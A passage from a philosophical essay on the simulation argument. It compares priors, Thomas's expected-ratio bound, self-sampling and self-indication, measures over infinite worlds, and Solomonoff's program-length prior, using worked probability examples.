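Whether two worlds are similar depends on how you describe them. Almost any two worlds with simulations are similar if the description is only "some people simulate other people, who believe various things", but no two of the ten worlds are similar if it mentions Joe's books and where they are. Carlsmith has no rule for choosing the right level of detail, and some of his cases are much less symmetrical than the bookshelf.

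The squid case needs a more abstract description, "one kind of animal simulates another, which wrongly expects to simulate a third", and we can be less sure that humans and squids are equally suited to each role. The tags are a bigger problem, because a world whose simulators tell simulated people the truth differs in structure from one whose simulators leave out the tags and lie about them. It isn't obvious from Bertha's quiz which of these worlds is more likely.

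Another problem arises when the simulated people differ from their simulators by degree. Suppose a government decides to simulate only people who are far happier than anyone now alive. Alternatively, we might be the happier people, simulated by people less happy than we are, and wrongly expect to simulate people happier still. To compare these possibilities, you need to estimate how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds. Happiness varies continuously, so treating every level as equally likely would lead to the box factory paradox, in which the probabilities depend on how the quantity is measured.

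Sometimes no matching alternative exists. If a government planned to create only people to whom simulation seems impossible, we couldn't be victims of that plan, because simulation seems possible to us. We might still be victims of some other deception, but the two maps would no longer be symmetric, and we would have to compare two quite different kinds of deceiver.

Similarity is therefore best seen as a way of arguing about priors when the worlds match. The bookshelf case is convincing because it is hard to think of a reason those books would be at the base level. As the cases get stranger, appealing to similarity helps less, and one has to defend a direct judgement about which worlds are likelier.

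### Does this justify selective doubt?

After the quiz, Joe still takes seriously the president's claim about how many simulations there will be, but no longer trusts the claim that his bookshelf isn't in one of them. Birch objected to this pattern, but Joe now has a reason for it that doesn't require deciding in advance which parts of his evidence to ignore. All ten worlds contain nine simulations, so moving credence from A to the others doesn't change how many he expects. The worlds differ in whether the bookshelf is in a simulation, so the same move makes him doubt where it is.

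But Bertha chose worlds that all had the same number of simulations. Suppose the government also announces that simulated people always hear false figures for how many simulations there are. If Joe is simulated, the figure he heard is then wrong, and Bertha can't draw nine matching maps that contain it. She would have to compare worlds with three simulations, or three million, and she couldn't learn from the announcement how likely each was. In the original story, Joe can keep the figure only because Bertha assumed that simulated people hear the same one. The argument therefore supports selective doubt where that assumption is reasonable, but in other cases the problem has to be settled in choosing a prior.

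That is some progress, since it shows how strong a prior Joe needs if he refuses to doubt. Suppose he insists on giving 70% to A and only 1% to B1 to B9 together. Each of those nine worlds gets about 0.11%, so he must have thought A about 630 times as likely as any one of them before he observed anything. With a billion simulations and the same percentages, he would need to have favoured A by a factor of 70 billion. Such a prior is consistent with probability theory, so Carlsmith can only ask why anyone who had seen nothing but a photograph of some books would be so sure where they were.

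People who set nothing aside can reply that they never had a prior about Joe's books and don't have to answer the angel. But if their credences obey the rules of probability and they update by conditionalization, we can work backwards from their present credences and evidence to the preference they imply. To avoid the factor of 70 billion, they have to claim to have evidence that a simulated person couldn't have, as externalists do. Otherwise they have to give up the idea that credences come from a prior and evidence, and say what replaces it.

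### Why not solipsism?

Taking Bertha's map seriously doesn't require taking solipsism seriously, even though a world containing only Joe's mind would also contain all of his experiences. Her map is similar to the ordinary story in a way that solipsism isn't. Joe's own map already included simulated people, and Bertha only moved his bookshelf to one of the places he had drawn. Joe's map included no minds that exist alone, so it has no such place to move the bookshelf to.

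Solipsism also explains experience badly. If nothing outside the mind produces or constrains its experiences, the prior has to be spread over every possible sequence of them. A visual field of only 1,000 dots, each black or white, has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible pictures. If all of them were equally likely, the chance of seeing the same picture twice in a row would be about 1 in 10^301, whereas in a world of stable objects such repetition is ordinary. A solipsist could propose a mind that happens to have orderly experiences, but that is a much more specific hypothesis, and the argument about simulations gives no reason to assign it a high prior.

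The same goes for an isolated brain in a vat. Carlsmith notes that his argument allows this hypothesis to be arbitrarily unlikely compared with a world that contains no such brains. The argument applies to worlds where most observers of some kind are in the sceptical situation, and it matters only if we have some reason to think we live in such a world. A cosmology full of Boltzmann brains might give us that kind of reason to worry that we are Boltzmann brains, and Carlsmith suspects that parts of his argument and the Boltzmann brain argument either both succeed or both fail.

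Carlsmith also considers an indirect route back to general scepticism. If our situation is as strange as a simulation, it seems plausible that it could well be strange in some other way. Suppose that someone starts with 0.1% on being simulated and 0.1% on all other sceptical scenarios combined, such as evil demons and brains in vats. If the argument raises the first figure to 30%, and the two must stay equal, the second also rises to 30%. Carlsmith would give up the assumption that they must stay equal, because the argument may give us strong grounds for thinking that if our situation is strange, it is probably a simulation. This reply doesn't settle how much credence the other scenarios deserve.

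### Can anyone consult such a prior?

Nobody remembers being asked for their beliefs before birth, and even in the story of the angel, the unborn person already knows what books, computers and the twenty-first century are. A mind without any knowledge wouldn't understand the photograph, let alone find the books ordinary. We judge the books neutral because we have spent our lives among books, so this judgment may not be a prior at all.

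A historian who knows that Napoleon lost at Waterloo can still estimate his chances on the morning of the battle, as long as she doesn't use the result. Answering Bertha's question takes the same kind of judgement. If there is one unsimulated history and one simulated copy, is there any reason to expect these books in one and not the other? We can consider this without forgetting what we know. But the historian still relies on everything else she knows about armies, and nobody can give an equally good account of which books simulators would include. When the question is about the whole world, we can only set aside our knowledge one piece at a time, and we may not notice what is left.

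Priors are open to argument. The ur-prior is a reconstruction, so we can revise it without claiming that anybody once held it. Another objection is that if you change your mind after hearing about Bertha, you have just learned something and updated on it like any other evidence. In one sense you have, but what you learned is that two of your opinions don't fit together, as you might if someone found an error in your arithmetic. The story contains no news about where bookshelves are.

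More evidence won't bring people with different priors closer to agreement about the ten worlds, though it often does on other questions, because all ten predict the same observations. If Joe starts out thinking A 630 times as likely as B1, he will still think so after examining every book he owns.

Weatherson's suspicion about moving from "no reason to think one likelier" to "equally likely" applies to Bertha's quiz too. But the probabilities needn't be exactly equal, since enough simulated people would outweigh any fixed preference for the base level. Simulators might prefer interesting lives, which would make an uneventful life like yours likelier at the base level than in a simulation. Even if it were a million times as likely, a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one would still leave odds of a thousand to one that you are simulated.

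A large enough number of simulations can also outweigh judgements that seem sound. Suppose a civilisation runs an enormous variety of simulations, including futuristic cooking shows. You are a terrible cook and take no interest in food, so your experiences are far more likely in an ordinary early history than in a cooking show. But if there are enough cooking shows, you should still think you are more likely to be in one than in the early history of the civilisation that made them. A cooking show needn't be the most likely explanation overall, since other simulations would fit your life better. The conclusion is still odd enough to raise doubts about whether such small probabilities should carry so much weight.

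### What is left for science to do?

The argument from priors rules out believing both that nearly everyone in your observer class is simulated and that you aren't. It leaves open whether you should expect few simulated people or suspect that you are simulated. The argument would hardly matter without some reason to take large numbers of simulated people seriously. You could agree that you would probably be simulated if most people with exactly your experiences were, and carry on as before, because you have no reason to expect many exact duplicates. Estimates of computing power, the survival of civilisations and the possibility of digital minds give you a reason to take large numbers of simulated people seriously in broader classes, whose members don't all have exactly your experiences.

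Science also bears on No update. If simulators take shortcuts that leave traces, as Chalmers suspects, then finding them would be evidence that we are simulated, and a careful search that found none would count somewhat against it. The books on Joe's shelf can't provide such evidence, because both maps contain them.

When Mara considers the physics she had set aside, its effect on her credence depends on what simulators would teach her about physics. Suppose that before considering any physics, she thinks it equally likely that she is unsimulated in a world with no simulations and that she is simulated in a world full of them. She then takes into account that the physics she remembers allows planet-sized computers. Suppose that half the worlds with no simulations have physics like this. If simulators always copy their own physics, and only such physics allows them to run many simulations,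 a simulated Mara would be certain to remember physics of this kind. Her credence in being simulated should rise to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If simulators instead invent physics for their creations, and half of what they invent allows such computers, she is equally likely to remember such physics whether or not she is simulated, so her credence should stay at 50%.

Mara can reason like this without assuming that her physics is true outside the room. She only needs to ask how likely she was to remember it in each case. But she can't tell from her memories whether simulators copy or invent, so she would have to get that from her prior as well.

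## How probable is simulation once the constraint is accepted?

Mara can't believe both that nearly everyone in her observer class is simulated and that she is an exception, but this constraint doesn't tell her how likely it is that she is simulated. Carlsmith considers a person who began by taking it for granted that they were unsimulated, and gave 20% to simulated people being the vast majority. The constraint says that this 20% is in the wrong place, but they could move it in several ways:

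- They could decide that simulated people are rare after all, and stay almost certain that they are unsimulated.
- They could keep the 20% on worlds full of simulated people and accept that they are simulated if they live in one, which makes their credence in being simulated about 20%.
- They could keep their opinion of how likely such worlds are supposing that they are unsimulated, which turns out to make them almost certain that they are simulated.

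All three results satisfy the constraint. Carlsmith finds the first dogmatic if the only reason to accept it is to avoid concluding that one is simulated. Accepting it for that reason is like the scientist at the red button deciding that the button must be about to fail, because otherwise she would probably be one of the copies.

### The published figures

Most published estimates follow the second option. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence about evenly between his three alternatives, which gives roughly a third to being simulated. In 2008 he hesitantly put it at around 20%. In his 2025 FAQ he gives it a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He adds that people often find one of the three alternatives obviously true but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident. Chalmers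 puts the probability of being simulated at 25% or more.

Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* reported an estimate of about 50% by the astronomer David Kipping. It is easy to see where a figure like this comes from. Give a credence of one half to conscious simulations being impossible, and the other half to a world with N simulated histories for each unsimulated one. By the indifference principle, the credence in being simulated is then

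0.5 × N / (N + 1),

which is 49.95% if N is 1,000 and never reaches 50% however large N gets. Almost the whole answer comes from the choice of one half at the start.

The other estimates work the same way. Each starts from a judgment of how likely it is that something keeps simulated people rare, and most of the remaining probability goes to being simulated. Harris points out in a summary of Thomas's work that such an argument can be no stronger than one's belief that simulated people are in the majority.

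### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas thinks the same evidence supports a much higher probability. He agrees that we have little reason to be confident that R, the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, is high, since our science may not describe the base level if we are simulated. But if we suppose that we are unsimulated, our science does describe the base level, and we can use it to estimate what our descendants might do there. They probably won't simulate their own twenty-first century, but they might, and Bostrom's estimates imply that they could do so an enormous number of times with little of their computing power. Even a small chance of an enormous R makes the expected value of R large.

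Thomas shows that this expected value sets a minimum for the odds of being simulated. Let all probabilities be those of someone who knows only that they belong to a certain observer class, such as people on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. For any possible ratio r, the indifference principle says that they are r times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated if R is r. So

Pr(simulated and R = r) = r × Pr(unsimulated and R = r).

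Adding this up over every value of r gives

Pr(simulated) ≥ Pr(unsimulated) × E(R | unsimulated),

where E(R | unsimulated) is the average of the possible values of R, weighted by how likely each is supposing that one is unsimulated. Dividing by Pr(unsimulated) gives the result:

Pr(simulated) / Pr(unsimulated) ≥ E(R | unsimulated).

The two sides are equal if every world with simulated members of the class also has unsimulated ones. If simulators invented a twenty-first century that never happened at the base level, R would be undefined in their world, because the number of unsimulated members, which R divides by, would be zero. Such worlds can only add to the probability of being simulated.

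The derivation uses only the indifference principle and ordinary probability theory, so we can also use it to work out what the published figures imply. Someone who assigns a probability of a third to being simulated has odds of 1 to 2, so their expected R, if they are unsimulated, can't be more than a half. They must therefore think that if we are unsimulated, the chance that R is a billion is no more than one in two billion. Bostrom similarly concluded in 2003 that unless we are in a simulation now, we are wrong to think there is a significant chance that our descendants will run many simulations of their ancestors. Thomas finds it more natural to keep believing in the significant chance and give up the confidence that we are unsimulated.

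### One per cent of what?

Suppose that R is either 0 or a million, and that someone who has studied the science says there is a 1% chance that it is a million. The 1% could mean two things.

The 1% could be the chance that R is a million, supposing that we are unsimulated. The expected value of R on that supposition is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the odds are 10,000 to 1 that we are simulated. If we give 99 units of credence to being unsimulated with R at 0, and 1 unit to being unsimulated with R at a million, the indifference principle requires us to give a million units to being simulated with R at a million. The odds are then 1,000,000 to 100, or 10,000 to 1.

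Or it could mean that the chance is 1% before anyone supposes anything about who they are. Then there is a 99% chance that R is 0, in which case we are certainly unsimulated. In the remaining 1% of cases, we are almost certainly simulated, with only about a one-in-a-million chance of being unsimulated.

| | 1% supposing we are unsimulated | 1% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated, R = 0 | 0.0099% | 99% |
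| Unsimulated, R = a million | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| Simulated, R = a million | 99.99% | 0.999999% |
| Overall chance that R is a million | 99.99% | 1% |
| Chance that R is a million, supposing we are unsimulated | 1% | about 1 in 100 million |
| Expected R, supposing we are unsimulated | 10,000 | about 0.01 |

Thomas's result holds in both columns, since an expected R of about 0.01 gives odds of about 1 to 99. The columns rest on different assumptions about what the science shows. If it shows what would probably happen at the base level supposing that we live there, the first column is right and we are almost certainly simulated. If it shows how likely a world full of simulated people is, the second is right and we probably aren't simulated.

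### Can the forecast change?

Carlsmith accepts the mathematics but thinks we are free to change the forecast. He imagines a civilisation with overwhelming evidence that nobody will ever run a simulation. The universe is finite and empty except for humans, and simulations seem to need more resources than any civilisation could supply. A binding law forbids them, everyone abhors the idea, and an asteroid will probably kill everybody soon. The world's best forecasters, who take it for granted that they are not simulated, give a one-in-a-billion chance that this evidence is misleading and that humanity will eventually run a billion billion simulations of the present period. The expected value of R is then about a billion, so Thomas's result gives odds of about a billion to one in favour of these people being simulated.

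Carlsmith thinks this conclusion would follow if they accepted the forecast, but that they needn't accept it. The forecasters hadn't considered the simulation argument. They assign a probability of one in a billion to being unsimulated in a world where R is a billion billion, but the constraint allows at most one in a billion billion. Anyone who accepts the constraint has to reject that figure, and Carlsmith sees no special reason to keep the forecasters' view of what is likely if they are unsimulated. In a simpler case, a person might start by assigning 99% to being unsimulated in a world with no simulations and 1% to being unsimulated in a world with a billion of them. They could move nearly all of the 1% to being simulated and leave the 99% unchanged. Thomas's conclusion follows only if they keep the ratio of 99 to 1 between the two unsimulated possibilities.

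Thomas could answer that this ratio is the part the forecasters have most reason to keep. They were asked what would happen if they were unsimulated, and they learn nothing from the simulation argument about asteroids, laws or the cost of computing. Suppose that next year a government at the base level will roll a fair hundred-sided die, and will create a million simulated people for every unsimulated one only if it lands on 100. Supposing that I live there before the roll, my credence that it will land on 100 should surely be 1%, but Carlsmith's approach would require me to lower it to about one in a hundred million.

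This answer is strong for a die, but forecasts about distant descendants rarely rest on known chances. A forecaster who estimates one in a billion couldn't learn from any record of past predictions that the estimate should have been one in a billion billion, and Thomas's conclusion can depend on the difference. His argument is better supported when the chance of many simulations is around 1% than in Carlsmith's extreme case.

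Carlsmith grants a conditional version of the argument: for any suitable observer class, either the expected R is low supposing that we are unsimulated, or we are almost certainly simulated. He admits that a high expected R and some real chance of being unsimulated both seem reasonable, and that we have to give up one of them. He also notes that the same reasoning can favour being unsimulated. If we expected a very high number of unsimulated people per simulated person, supposing that we were simulated, we would have to be almost certain that we were unsimulated. We can't consistently hold this expectation together with a high expected R supposing that we are unsimulated.

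### Comparing worlds of different sizes

The die example shows why it is hard to choose between the two columns. The die is fair, so the chance of a 100 seems to be 1% both to someone who knows they live before the roll and to someone outside the world, such as the unborn Joe before he knows who he will be. But a person who doesn't know whether they are simulated can't use both figures. If they assign 1% to a 100 overall, they must assign it about one in a hundred million when they suppose that they live before the roll. If they instead assign 1% on that supposition, they must be 99.99% confident overall that the die has landed on 100.

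Two rival rules in anthropic reasoning differ on whether having more observers makes a world more probable. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from your reference class, meaning all the observers you count as your peers, in whichever world is real. A world isn't more probable just because it has more people in it. Under the self-indication assumption, you multiply the probability of each world by the number of observers in it who might be you. Your existence is then evidence for a populous world, much as drawing a winning ticket is evidence that the lottery had many winners.

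The two rules agree about the red and blue jackets but disagree about the die. Suppose there is one unsimulated person whatever the die shows, and a million simulated people as well if it lands on 100.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the small world | 99 | 99 × 1 |
| Weight of the large world | 1 | 1 × 1,000,001 |
| Credence in being simulated | about 1% | about 99.99% |
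| Credence in a 100, supposing you live before the roll | about 1 in 100 million | 1% |

These are the two columns of the earlier example. Thomas doesn't assume self-indication, and in the working-paper version of his argument he describes self-sampling as generally much stronger than the principle he needs. But anyone who starts from an outsider's 1% needs something like self-indication to get Thomas's odds. He avoids choosing a rule by starting from what an unsimulated person should expect, but that expectation already depends on how one compares large and small worlds.

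Another problem with self-sampling is that its answer depends on whom you include in your reference class. Suppose that both worlds also contain a billion other observers, such as creatures on distant planets, who are certainly not you. If you include them, being one of the few people in your situation is very surprising in the small world and much less surprising in the large one. The odds that you are simulated then rise from about 1 to 99 to about 9,990 to 1, almost the self-indication figure, even though nothing about the die, the simulations or your own situation has changed. Carlsmith finds such reference classes mysterious and arbitrary.

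Carlsmith prefers self-indication, whose best-known problem is a case called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable. Most people think she is being absurd, but Carlsmith suggests that we consider agreeing with her.

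This preference makes his reply to Thomas harder to defend. With self-indication, an outsider's 1% chance of a million simulations gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that he is simulated. To keep his credence in being simulated at 1%, he would have to start with an outsider's chance of about one in a hundred million. He could do that, but he would need a reason to think so many simulations that unlikely before counting anybody. His thesis leaves open how the two assumptions affect simulation arguments.

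### A second condition on the observer class

So far the reasoner has known only that they belong to the class. To apply the result to someone with a lifetime of evidence, Thomas needs two conditions. The first is that the rest of their evidence doesn't change their odds of being simulated, which is what admissibility required before. The second, which is new, is that this evidence doesn't change the expected value of R, supposing that they are unsimulated.

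Carlsmith doesn't need this second condition, because the constraint takes the fraction f as given. Thomas needs it because he has to estimate R. Suppose the expected R is 10 for someone who knows only that they live on a world like twenty-first-century Earth. The result guarantees them odds of at least 10 to 1. They then learn that a rich enthusiast has promised to run simulations, which raises the expected R to 10,000. They can't conclude that their odds are now at least 10,000 to 1, because the guarantee was for people who lacked this information. They would have to add the enthusiast to the definition of the class and check what the expected R was for that narrower class.

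A narrower class makes both conditions easier to meet. If the class includes everything a person knows, it leaves out no evidence that could change the result. But few simulated people will have exactly that person's evidence, so the expected R will be low. A broader class can have a high expected R, but it leaves out more evidence that might matter. Thomas thinks this trade-off is the main difficulty for his argument, and that Bostrom's has it too. The conditions only need to hold roughly, since the conclusion can still hold despite a fairly large error if the expected R is large enough.

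### Would finding simulations make it more likely that we are in one?

Thomas uses the second condition to argue that discovering many simulations, or being about to run them ourselves, wouldn't necessarily justify confidence that we are simulated. Many people believe it would, and Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have both claimed so.

He takes one reason from the philosopher Peter Lewis. Suppose people at the base level create 100 simulated worlds, and people in each of those create 100 more, where nobody creates any. There are then 10,101 worlds, and 99% of them contain no simulations. If the worlds are equally populous, the odds of being simulated are 10,100 to 1. Now suppose you discover that your world contains simulations. Only the base level and the first 100 simulated worlds fit this, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. You should still think you are simulated, but with less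 reason than before.

You can't see what is going on inside a laboratory's computers, so you might learn only that it appears to be running simulations. That would raise the probability that you are simulated only if you were more likely to see such evidence in a simulated life than in an unsimulated one, and Thomas sees no reason to expect this. He allows that the conclusion may be different if the simulations contain exact duplicates of you, as in Dr Evil's case.

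The effect of a discovery also depends on which earlier column you started from. Suppose people at the base level discover simulations in their world whenever R is a million, and 1% of simulated people discover simulations in theirs.

| | 1% supposing we are unsimulated | 1% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being simulated before the discovery | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 99 |
| Odds of being simulated after it | 10,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

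The first reasoner already expected to be simulated and learns nothing from the discovery about whether they are. The second reasoner was confident of being unsimulated because they thought there were probably no simulations anywhere, and the discovery rules that out. So Bostrom and Greene are right about someone with the second reasoner's credences. If only one simulated person in a million made such a discovery, both reasoners would end up at even odds of being simulated, and the first would have become much less confident of it.

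### Far-fetched worlds with enormous populations

Even for someone who doesn't mind being simulated, it is hard to accept how strongly self-indication favours worlds that contain more people with their evidence. Suppose that in an ordinary world, Carlsmith's civilisation is right about everything, including that simulation is impossible in practice and that the asteroid is on its way. In a crowded world, a civilisation with quite different physics runs 10^18 simulations of people who have exactly the same evidence. The crowded world seems absurd, so suppose you start out thinking it a trillion times less likely than the ordinary one. If each history has the same population, self-indication multiplies the crowded world's probability relative to the ordinary one by 10^18, which makes it a million times more likely.

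Learning more science doesn't help, because simulated people would read the same textbooks and see the same asteroid. The method would even let you dismiss theories of mind on which no computer can be conscious just because worlds where those theories are true have fewer observers, without answering any of the arguments for them. It also applies without computers, since a world with enough demons, each deceiving someone into believing they live an ordinary life, could outweigh the ordinary world in the same way.

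The pattern resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Here the size of the population takes the place of the reward. If you decide that the crowded world is 10^20 times less likely than the ordinary one, somebody can propose a world with 10^30 simulations.

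One way to limit this is to apply Bostrom's indifference principle only among people in the same world, as he intended. You can then consider the crowded world as unlikely as you like. The constraint still holds, but you have no rule for comparing worlds of different sizes, and you need to compare them to reach an overall probability.

Self-sampling sets a more definite limit. If your reference class contains only people with your kind of evidence, the crowded world stays a trillion times less likely than the ordinary one. This limit weakens if the class also includes many observers elsewhere, as it did in the die example.

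A third possibility is to keep self-indication and choose a prior in which probability falls faster than population rises. Anyone who thinks they might be unsimulated needs some restriction of this kind. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, R is 10 with probability 0.9, 100 with probability 0.09, 1,000 with probability 0.009, and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, but each possibility adds 9 to the expected value of R, so the expected value is infinite. By Thomas's result, your credence in being unsimulated would then have to be zero. It can be above zero only if very large values of R are less probable than this. Consistency doesn't determine how much less probable, and a penalty chosen only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is open to the charge of dogmatism that Carlsmith made against the first way of revising one's credences. A penalty based on how complicated each world is would be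 less arbitrary, but it would work only if it were steep enough.

Thomas's own argument doesn't depend on the crowded world. It starts from what might happen at the base level if we live there, and we have at least some evidence about that. One can therefore accept the argument for a 1% chance of a million simulations while refusing to rely on probabilities of one in 10^18. The theorem applies to both cases, but we can estimate a 1% chance more reliably than a chance of one in 10^18.

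### What should Mara think?

Thomas's approach suits Mara better than Bostrom's because it doesn't require her to describe the world outside a simulation, which her science couldn't do. She only has to suppose that she is unsimulated and learned her physics honestly, then ask how many simulated people in her state the world would contain. She can't forecast what her descendants will do, so she has to estimate R for the whole history of the base level.

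Suppose her science suggests a 1% chance that there are a million simulated people in her state for every unsimulated one, and a 99% chance that no one in her state is simulated.

| How Mara reasons | Her credence that she is simulated |
|---|---|
| She accepts only the constraint | Anything from near 0 to near 100% |
| She divides her credence evenly between Bostrom's three alternatives, ignoring the 1% | About 33% |
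| She treats the 1% as the overall chance, or uses self-sampling with only people in her state as peers | About 1% |
| She uses self-sampling and counts a billion other observers as peers | About 99.99% |
| She treats the 1% as the chance supposing that she is unsimulated, or uses self-indication | About 99.99% |
| She uses self-indication and lets in far-fetched worlds of any size | As close to 100% as the prior allows |

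Better estimates of computing power would change the 1% but wouldn't help her choose which row to use. If she thought it equally reasonable to read the 1% as an overall probability or as a probability on the supposition that she is unsimulated, and averaged the two answers, her credence that she is simulated would be about 50%. Raising the million to a billion would barely change that average, but giving the second reading a weight of 10% instead of 50% would lower it to about 11%.

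## Can the starting prior be written down exactly?

So far, Mara has guessed her starting credences. She assumed a 50% chance of one kind of world, or a 1% chance of a million simulations, and her answer depended on the assumption. She wouldn't have to guess if a formula gave a definite prior to every possible world and to being each observer in it. The simplest candidate gives equal credence to being each observer in a world, which works for ten people in white rooms but not for infinitely many people.

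### Infinitely many people

The world could plausibly be infinite. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) pointed out that the cosmological theories then most in favour imply an infinite world, with infinitely many planets, stars and galaxies. If such a world contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, the fraction f has no value, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined.

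Equal credence fails too. Standard probability theory assumes countable additivity, which means that if no two claims in a list can both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list never ends. In an example from MIT's lecture notes *Countable Additivity*, God has picked a positive whole number and you have no idea which. If you give every number the same probability r, and r is above zero, the probabilities of enough numbers will add up to more than 1. With r at one in a million, for instance, the probabilities of the first two million numbers add up to 2. If r is zero, the probabilities of all the numbers add up to zero, although God certainly picked one. So no value of r works. The same problem arises if you know you are one of infinitely many observers and give equal credence to being each of them.

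Weatherson used this against Elga's principle that a person should give equal credence to being any of the people whose situations are indistinguishable from their own. In his example, Dr Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of a woman called Morgan. Every fifty years he wipes their memories. In invisible ink, he writes a serial number on each duplicate's left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right leg. Every fifty-year stretch feels the same to the duplicates.

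Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right number. If she reads 57 on her left leg, the answer is yes for only 58 possible right numbers, 0 to 57, and no for infinitely many others, so indifference gives a probability of 0. If she instead reads 68 on her right leg, only 68 possible left numbers are too small, so indifference gives a probability of 1. The same would happen with any other numbers, so Morgan knows in advance that reading her left leg would make her certain the answer is no, and that reading her right leg would make her certain it is yes.

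This is a contradiction only if countable additivity holds. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it rules out an even spread over the whole numbers. Easwaran notes that people often justify the rule by the many theorems that depend on it, and that many philosophers have followed de Finetti in challenging it. But if Morgan rejected countable additivity, Morgan would also have to give up a principle that is hard to do without: if a claim has the same probability whichever item on a complete list of possibilities is true, then it has that probability now. Weatherson finds this principle more plausible than Elga's, though he doesn't think the case is decisive. Dropping countable additivity also might not save indifference. *Beyond Finite Additivity* defends another rule that forbids an even spread over the whole numbers, and leaves open whether to accept countable additivity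 as well.

Weatherson would again use sets of probabilities. If Morgan learned that her left number was small, her credence could cover a narrow range just above 0, and the range would be wider for larger numbers. This treats all the duplicates alike without contradiction, but it doesn't give Mara an exact prior.

### Counting inside a growing sphere

One could try to define f as the value the simulated fraction settles at as people are listed, but this value depends on the order of the list. It is a half if simulated and unsimulated people alternate, and three quarters if three simulated people come before each unsimulated one. Both lists can include exactly the same people, because both groups are infinite.

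Bostrom suggests using people's positions to fix the order. His method picks a point in spacetime, draws a sphere around it, and finds the fraction of observations inside that are of a certain type. It then takes the value this fraction approaches as the sphere grows without limit. For simulated people, he would centre the sphere on the base-level computer that ultimately runs our simulation, and let it grow at the base level.

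*Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016) defends a version of this method for simple cases. In one, black and white houses cover an infinite plain like the squares of a chessboard, with one person born in each. Somebody who hasn't seen the outside of their house should presumably be 50% confident that it is black, and taking the share of black houses within ever larger circles gives that result. One could list the houses so that only every third one was black, but the list would have to jump around the plain in ever larger leaps. Dorr and Arntzenius prefer the circles for their simplicity, and accept that simplicity can make one prior more reasonable than another.

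Two simple methods sometimes give different answers. In another of their cases, houses stand along an infinite road with a wall across it, 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. One method counts houses over longer and longer stretches of road, extending each stretch by equal distances in both directions. This gives about 100 western houses for every eastern one, so the probability of living in the west is 100/101. The other method extends each stretch by equal numbers of houses in both directions, which gives a probability of one half. If everyone in the west were simulated and everyone in the east unsimulated, a resident who couldn't see outside would be about 99% confident of being simulated if they used the first method and 50% confident if they used the second.

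Bostrom's method has a further problem in real cosmology. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that relativistic spacetime has no useful equivalent of a four-dimensional sphere. The nearest equivalents generally already contain infinitely many observers, so one can't calculate the fraction inside them.

### Averaging the simple methods

Dorr and Arntzenius begin with finite worlds and count observers' time instead of the number of observers. Given any hypothesis about what such a world is like, they set the prior probability of having a property equal to the expected share of all observer-time that people with that property take up.

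Carroll objected to this type of reasoning with a case like the one about creatures on Jupiter. Two theories differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the lizards would make hardly any difference if both theories already included quadrillions of observers elsewhere. If there are no observers elsewhere, they accept that being human is strong evidence against the lizards, and compare this to a discovery about DNA. If one theory made creatures with two types of base pair normal and another made them very rare, finding that we have two would clearly favour the first, and they doubt that being a lizard is different in any way that matters. A blog post, *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. If we identify the star by pointing at it, the hypothesis is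 that many lizards live somewhere other than where we are, which doesn't make it especially likely that we would be lizards.

For infinite worlds, Dorr and Arntzenius define a "measure" as a rule that assigns each property a share of the observers. They recommend averaging simple measures that disagree, with more weight on the simpler ones. On the uneven road, equal weights would give a credence of about 75% that one lives in the west.

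Cosmologists need such a rule because, on many models of the early universe, space keeps inflating forever and producing new pockets like the one we live in. They have proposed several measures, some of which give bizarre results. One measure counts everything up to a certain time and then lets the time increase. New pockets form so fast that the youngest always vastly outnumber the rest, so almost all observers are ones that formed by chance in the heat just after their own Big Bang. Tegmark has called the choice of measure the greatest crisis in physics. Dorr and Arntzenius are less worried, because a measure that makes our evidence extremely improbable gets almost no weight in the average once we take that evidence into account, so it is enough for the average to include one sensible measure.

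This remedy is less useful for Mara because simulated people in her state see exactly what unsimulated ones see, whereas the freaks in the heat see nothing like her room. Two measures could assign her experiences the same probability but give different proportions of simulated people among those having them. Nothing she observed would then change the weights on the two measures, and someone on the uneven road would stay at 75% until the doors opened.

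*Against Self-Location* draws a more sceptical conclusion from Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random line across a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how one chooses the line. It argues that reason alone can't establish indifference or other popular rules for self-locating credences. Dorr and Arntzenius don't claim to derive theirs that way. They admit that we have to judge which measures are simple, and that no precise list of axioms would settle which ones are.

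### A weight for every program

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does define simplicity precisely. It uses a universal computer, one that can run any program that any other computer can run, given suitable instructions. Programs are strings of ones and zeros, and the computer is set up so that no complete program is the beginning of another. If someone chose the input by tossing a fair coin for each digit, a particular program of length n would come up with probability 2^−n. The prior probability of a series of observations is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with it:

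P(observations) = sum of 2^−(length), over every program that outputs them.

Suppose that Mara's lamp begins to flicker. Once a minute she writes 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and after seven minutes she has 1010101. A 10-bit program makes the lamp alternate for ever. A 13-bit program makes it alternate for seven minutes and then stay on. Their weights are 2^−10, or 1/1,024, and 2^−13, or 1/8,192. Ignoring all other programs, Mara's credence that the lamp will now go off should be

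(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + 1/8,192) = 8/9, or about 89%.

If it does go off, she can discard the longer program. Real programs for her experiences would be far longer, but the comparison depends only on the difference in length. Each extra bit halves the weight, so 100 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10^30.

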